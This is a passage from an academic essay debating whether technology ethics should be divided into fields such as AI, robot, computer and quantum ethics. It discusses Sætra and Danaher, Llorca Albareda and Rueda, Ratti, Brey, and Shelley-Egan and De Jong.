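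Sætra and Danaher worry that people in narrow fields will miss work at a more general level. The knowledge missing in Mussgnug's examples is about as specific as AI ethics, but it belongs to a profession, so a hierarchy of technologies wouldn't help anyone find it. Mussgnug accepts that some established norms are harmful and that people sometimes introduce a technology precisely to change them.

Sedlakova (2026), in *What ethical AI and robots could mean*, also wants ethicists to start with a specific use rather than with AI or robots in general. They should identify what the system is for, how people will interact with it, and the norms of the domain. In psychotherapy, for example, trust partly means that the therapist is responsible for what they do and can apologise, and it isn't clear that an apology from a chatbot would mean anything.

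But Sedlakova still thinks the type of technology matters. A robot occupies space and moves among people, which can raise their expectations of care, and Sedlakova says that analyses of AI without a body cannot fully capture the issues this raises. *Biopreservation in Agriculture and Food Systems* likewise calls for research tailored to specific tools and the sector that will use them. Neither work is about how to divide technology ethics, but both suggest that ethicists need to know about the artifact as well as the practice.

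### A possible reply

Llorca Albareda and Rueda don't make this argument in their commentary, but their best answer would probably be to grant that practices supply most of the specific norms and still defend fields of ethics devoted to particular types of technology.

Dividing ethics by practice also leads to duplication. Chatbots can give false advice in a fluent, confident tone, and Sedlakova notes that people in clinical settings may follow it because the style suggests authority the system lacks. Students and people with legal problems can be misled in the same way. If medical, educational and legal ethicists each study this alone, they will repeat much of each other's work. The encyclopedia.com article *Philosophy of Technology* objects that separate ethics for different technologies can deprive ethics of some "synergistic strengths", but its list of fields includes biomedical ethics,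 which people usually define by a practice.

The other reason is that a technology can change the practice whose standards people use to judge it. Before ultrasound and other prenatal tests, people caring for pregnant women rarely had to consider how to present a worrying result to parents who could still end the pregnancy. This is now an ordinary part of their work. Someone who evaluates ultrasound by the present aims of prenatal care is therefore using a standard that ultrasound has helped to shape. Noticing this requires following the device over time, which a field devoted to medical imaging might do better than one devoted to midwifery.

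Pareto and Torras could accept both points and reply that the points show a need for a body of research on artifacts, which doesn't have to be an ethics. The remaining dispute would be about what to call the research and who should organise it. The reply also doesn't settle how broad a type of technology should be. A confident tone is a problem with chatbots, but not with an AI system that only sorts parcels, so the argument from duplication might support a chatbot ethics more strongly than an AI ethics.

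## Whether a field of ethics needs sharp borders

A chatbot ethics would overlap heavily with AI ethics, and both would share topics with computer ethics. Llorca Albareda and Rueda's third argument is that such overlap is normal and doesn't count against a field. If they are right, no field of ethics needs clear borders, so it matters less whether neuroethics or nanoethics has them.

### The premise about clear and distinct fields

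Llorca Albareda and Rueda attribute to Sætra and Danaher the premise that a discipline must be "clear and distinct", and that a field that isn't shouldn't be called a discipline. They don't define the phrase, but they seem to mean that a field should have a well-defined subject matter that it doesn't share with its neighbours. The computing fields fail this test, since several of them cover privacy, for example, but Llorca Albareda and Rueda think the test itself is wrong.

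They first argue that working disciplines share many concepts and problems. Scientists have never achieved disciplinary purity in practice, and philosophers of science are giving up that ideal because they think it restricts research. Chemists and physicists, for example, both study how atoms bond, and nobody treats this overlap as a reason to close either discipline.

This argument is convincing up to a point. Blurred borders do little harm to a field with its own core of work, and chemistry has one. Chemists do a great deal that physicists don't, such as working out how to make new compounds. It is less clear that data ethics or digital ethics has such a core, and the comparison with chemistry doesn't help to decide whether they do.

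They also argue that applied ethics is partly constructed. Social and technological change keeps putting people in new situations, so some of the problems ethicists study didn't exist before. The mechanical ventilator, for example, let doctors keep a patient's heart beating after the brain had permanently stopped working, so people had to decide whether such a patient was dead. That question involved neurology, intensive care, organ transplants and the law, and the existing divisions of ethics hadn't been made with it in mind.

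This explains why borders move, but a border can move and still be sharp at any given time, as national borders usually are. And if people construct the fields, they can also choose to construct fewer. The argument therefore doesn't settle which fields are worth having, and the obvious way to decide is to compare their benefits and drawbacks.

### Costs instead of definitions

It isn't clear that Sætra and Danaher hold the premise. The best evidence that they do is their wish to limit each narrower field to issues exclusive to it, which sounds like a demand that fields be distinct. But the passage that Llorca Albareda and Rueda quote against them reads more naturally as a complaint about effects. They say there that poorly defined boundaries lead to "general confusion and lack of consistency". In their conclusion, Sætra and Danaher object to proliferation's "negative consequences" and hope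 to avoid "confusion and a lack of navigability". If they thought that blurred fields were not disciplines at all, they would hardly need to mention these effects.

Read this way, the argument is that blurred borders make earlier work hard to find, so people repeat it, and that a better arrangement of fields would waste less of their time. This doesn't depend on what a discipline is, so Llorca Albareda and Rueda could be completely right about chemistry and physics without having answered it.

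The argument from the drawbacks of proliferation needs evidence that those drawbacks are large and that concentrating research at higher levels would reduce them. The confusion that led Zuber and colleagues to map the fields for developers is some evidence that the drawbacks are large. But they addressed it by explaining how the branches relate to one another and to normative ethics, and then working through an example, facial recognition in medicine. That might reduce the confusion without changing the fields.

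Some of the confusion also comes from differences between disciplines rather than from dividing ethics by technology. *Interdisciplinary Confusion and Resolution in the Context of Moral Machines* (2022) describes conflict and confusion within machine ethics, where most researchers come from moral philosophy or computer science and bring different concepts, practices and goals. They would probably still misunderstand each other if machine ethics became part of a broader field.

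### What well-articulated relations would look like

Llorca Albareda and Rueda propose another standard, that a field's relations with other fields, and with higher and lower levels of generality, should be "articulated and clarified". They don't say how to tell whether a field meets it.

Two fields of ethics can coordinate their work without a sharp line between them, as medical specialities do. A patient whose diabetes is damaging her eyes may see both a diabetes specialist and an eye surgeon. Their specialities overlap, but her family doctor knows where to send her, and each specialist reads the other's letters. Similarly, a robot ethicist writing about a care robot's camera would know that computer ethicists have already studied home video, and would start from their conclusions. The robot ethicist would then report anything the robot adds, such as its ability to follow someone from room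 to room, and computer ethicists would read the result.

The computing fields seem to do badly by this standard. Llorca Albareda and Rueda accept Sætra and Danaher's account of the current state of technology ethics. Sætra and Danaher's hierarchy is itself an attempt to explain how levels of generality relate to each other, so it is an odd target for a critic who wants that explanation.

If every field has to clarify its relation to every other, adding a tenth creates nine more relations to clarify. In a strict hierarchy, where each field below the top connects only to the one directly above it, a new field at the bottom adds just one. This is a reason to prefer a hierarchy as fields multiply, although some technologies, such as the brain implant, belong under two headings at once.

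### Three kinds of AI ethics

Ratti finds the growth of AI ethics chaotic and tries to organize the field by distinguishing three kinds of work. One example is a widely used program that estimated patients' health risks using past spending on health care as a stand-in for illness. People with poor access to care spend less on it, so the program rated Black patients as healthier than equally sick White patients. Ratti uses this case to illustrate one of the three kinds, ethics of AI, but it raises questions of all three.

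| Kind | What it studies | A question about the program | Main expertise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ethics and AI | Whether a system's tasks and goals fit existing moral and political commitments | Do patients have a right to an explanation of their scores? | Law, moral and political philosophy |
| Ethics in AI | How to build a system so that its data, training and model reflect given commitments | Which measure of fairness should its developers use? | AI and management |
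| Ethics of AI | How a system and the practices around it, such as medicine or education, shape each other | What happens when patients have unequal access to care? | Applied ethics, philosophy of technology, social science |

The division is a good example of the articulation that Llorca Albareda and Rueda want. Ratti leans towards a division of labour in which people working on "ethics and AI" decide which commitments matter, and people working on "ethics in AI" build them into systems. Ratti also thinks that no AI ethicist can cover all three kinds, so specialists have a reason to learn who does what.

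But Ratti also gives an example of the harm confusion can do. Critics often complain that principles such as fairness are too abstract for engineers to apply. Ratti thinks this is unfair to ethics and AI, where principles are meant to be general and communities have to weigh them and turn them into detailed standards. The complaint would be fair if someone offered such principles as ethics in AI. If Ratti is right, people have misunderstood each other because they confused two kinds of work, which is the sort of harm Sætra and Danaher worry about.

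Much of the content also seems to apply beyond AI. According to Ratti, even explainability, seemingly the only principle specific to AI, reduces to broader ones such as justice and respect for autonomy. Ethics in AI is more technical, but some of its tools are older than the current interest in AI. Ratti mentions k-anonymity and differential privacy, which computer scientists originally developed to protect individuals when sharing information from databases.

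Ethics of AI better supports Llorca Albareda and Rueda's case, because it requires close study of a particular system in its setting. Ratti argues that the health program's failure would have been hard to predict from the program alone. But one could divide robot ethics or computer ethics into the same three kinds. An engineer who builds privacy into a database may have more in common with one who builds it into an AI system than either has with a political philosopher who writes about AI. So the type of technology may not be the most useful basis for dividing the subject.

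### Cohesion without merging

Philip Brey gives a more optimistic history in *The Historical Development of Ethics of Emerging Technologies* (2025). He argues that technology ethics was fragmented in the early 2000s and became more cohesive in the late 2000s and 2010s. The philosopher James Moor had set the agenda in 2005 by arguing that digital, genetic, nano- and neurotechnologies would converge, so ethicists could not study them in isolation.

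Most of the cohesion Brey describes comes from shared methods. Ethicists of many technologies now use ethical impact assessment, which combines forecasting with applied ethics, or try to build values into a product while engineers are still designing it. But Brey says the fragmentation has changed only "in part". Most ethicists of technology, and many journals and conferences, still specialise in particular technologies, which limits contact between them.

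Brey's history is encouraging for Llorca Albareda and Rueda, because it suggests that a subject can become more cohesive while keeping its many fields. But the cohesion came largely from methods that apply to technologies in general, and Sætra and Danaher want more work at that level. Brey also helped to build the movement he describes, and he offers no measure of cohesion, such as how often researchers in one field cite those in another. His history doesn't necessarily conflict with Ratti's account, since methods across technology ethics could converge while one fast-growing part remained chaotic.

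### Quantum ethics as a test

Llorca Albareda and Rueda end their commentary by predicting that new fields such as "Virtual Reality Ethics" may emerge, depending partly on how prominent new technologies become in society. Quantum technologies are a useful test of this prediction. They rely on the behaviour of matter at very small scales, and include more sensitive sensors, more secure communication networks and computers that could solve certain problems much faster. By August 2023, at least 32 countries had a national quantum initiative or strategy.

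Kop (2021), in *Ethics in the Quantum Age*, proposed a layered ethics for quantum technology. One layer consists of familiar general norms that apply to all transformative technologies, and another is a new, context-specific ethics for what is peculiar to quantum technology. This resembles a mixed model of applied ethics. Kop argues that the context-specific layer is necessary because of counterintuitive phenomena such as entanglement, in which the states of separate particles are linked, and because quantum computing is probabilistic.

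Strange physics doesn't obviously create new moral questions. Someone whose neighbour spies on them with a very sensitive detector will object to the spying, however the detector works. Weather forecasts are probabilistic too, and nobody has needed a new kind of ethics for them. The case for a tailored layer of norms would be stronger if it started from a moral problem that the general norms handle badly.

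Shelley-Egan and De Jong make a similar point in more detail. They do not cite the exchange between the two pairs, so their article is independent evidence. They call quantum technologies "radical intensifiers" because they greatly strengthen existing capabilities and so make familiar problems more pressing. For example, a powerful quantum computer might break widely used forms of encryption, so an intruder could copy encrypted medical records today and read them once such a machine exists. That is a serious reason to act early, but any other advance in codebreaking would raise the same problem, so the problem seems to belong to computer ethics.

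Shelley-Egan and De Jong describe two opposite mistakes. People fall into the "novelty trap" when they focus on what is new about a technology and fail to learn from earlier ones, which ethicists have an incentive to do because novelty helps attract funding. The "nothing-new trap" is dismissing a development as a repeat of past concerns. Shelley-Egan and De Jong emphasise continuity because they think the current debate leans too far towards novelty, but they accept that a genuine break with the past might require new ethical frameworks.

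The warning about novelty supports Sætra and Danaher, but anyone who follows their hierarchy risks falling into the other trap. A researcher who expects to find the answer at a higher level may stop looking once a familiar label such as "privacy" seems to fit. Shelley-Egan and De Jong also use detailed knowledge of the technology to criticise the debate on a point that a general ethicist could easily miss. They point out that people discuss quantum computing far more than quantum sensing, even though sensors are closer to practical use.

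The prediction that new fields would emerge has had mixed results so far. In *Distributed Ethics?*, a 2026 conference paper, Seskir mapped publications, policies and initiatives by companies and community groups, and found that quantum ethics, unlike AI ethics, has not consolidated into a recognisable field. Some people work on managing risks such as broken encryption, others on principles for responsible innovation, and others on geopolitics, with no stable institutional centre. Ethical concerns often go straight into national strategies and industry standards.

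Llorca Albareda and Rueda said only that new fields might emerge, and the technology is still at an early stage, so this hardly refutes them. But it suggests that political attention and public money are not enough to create a field. The outcome also isn't quite what Sætra and Danaher hoped for, because the work hasn't been gathered at a more general level even though there is no separate field. People who write a company's quantum standards and people who write a government's quantum strategy can repeat each other's work even if neither group belongs to a field, and that may make it harder for each to find out what the other has done.
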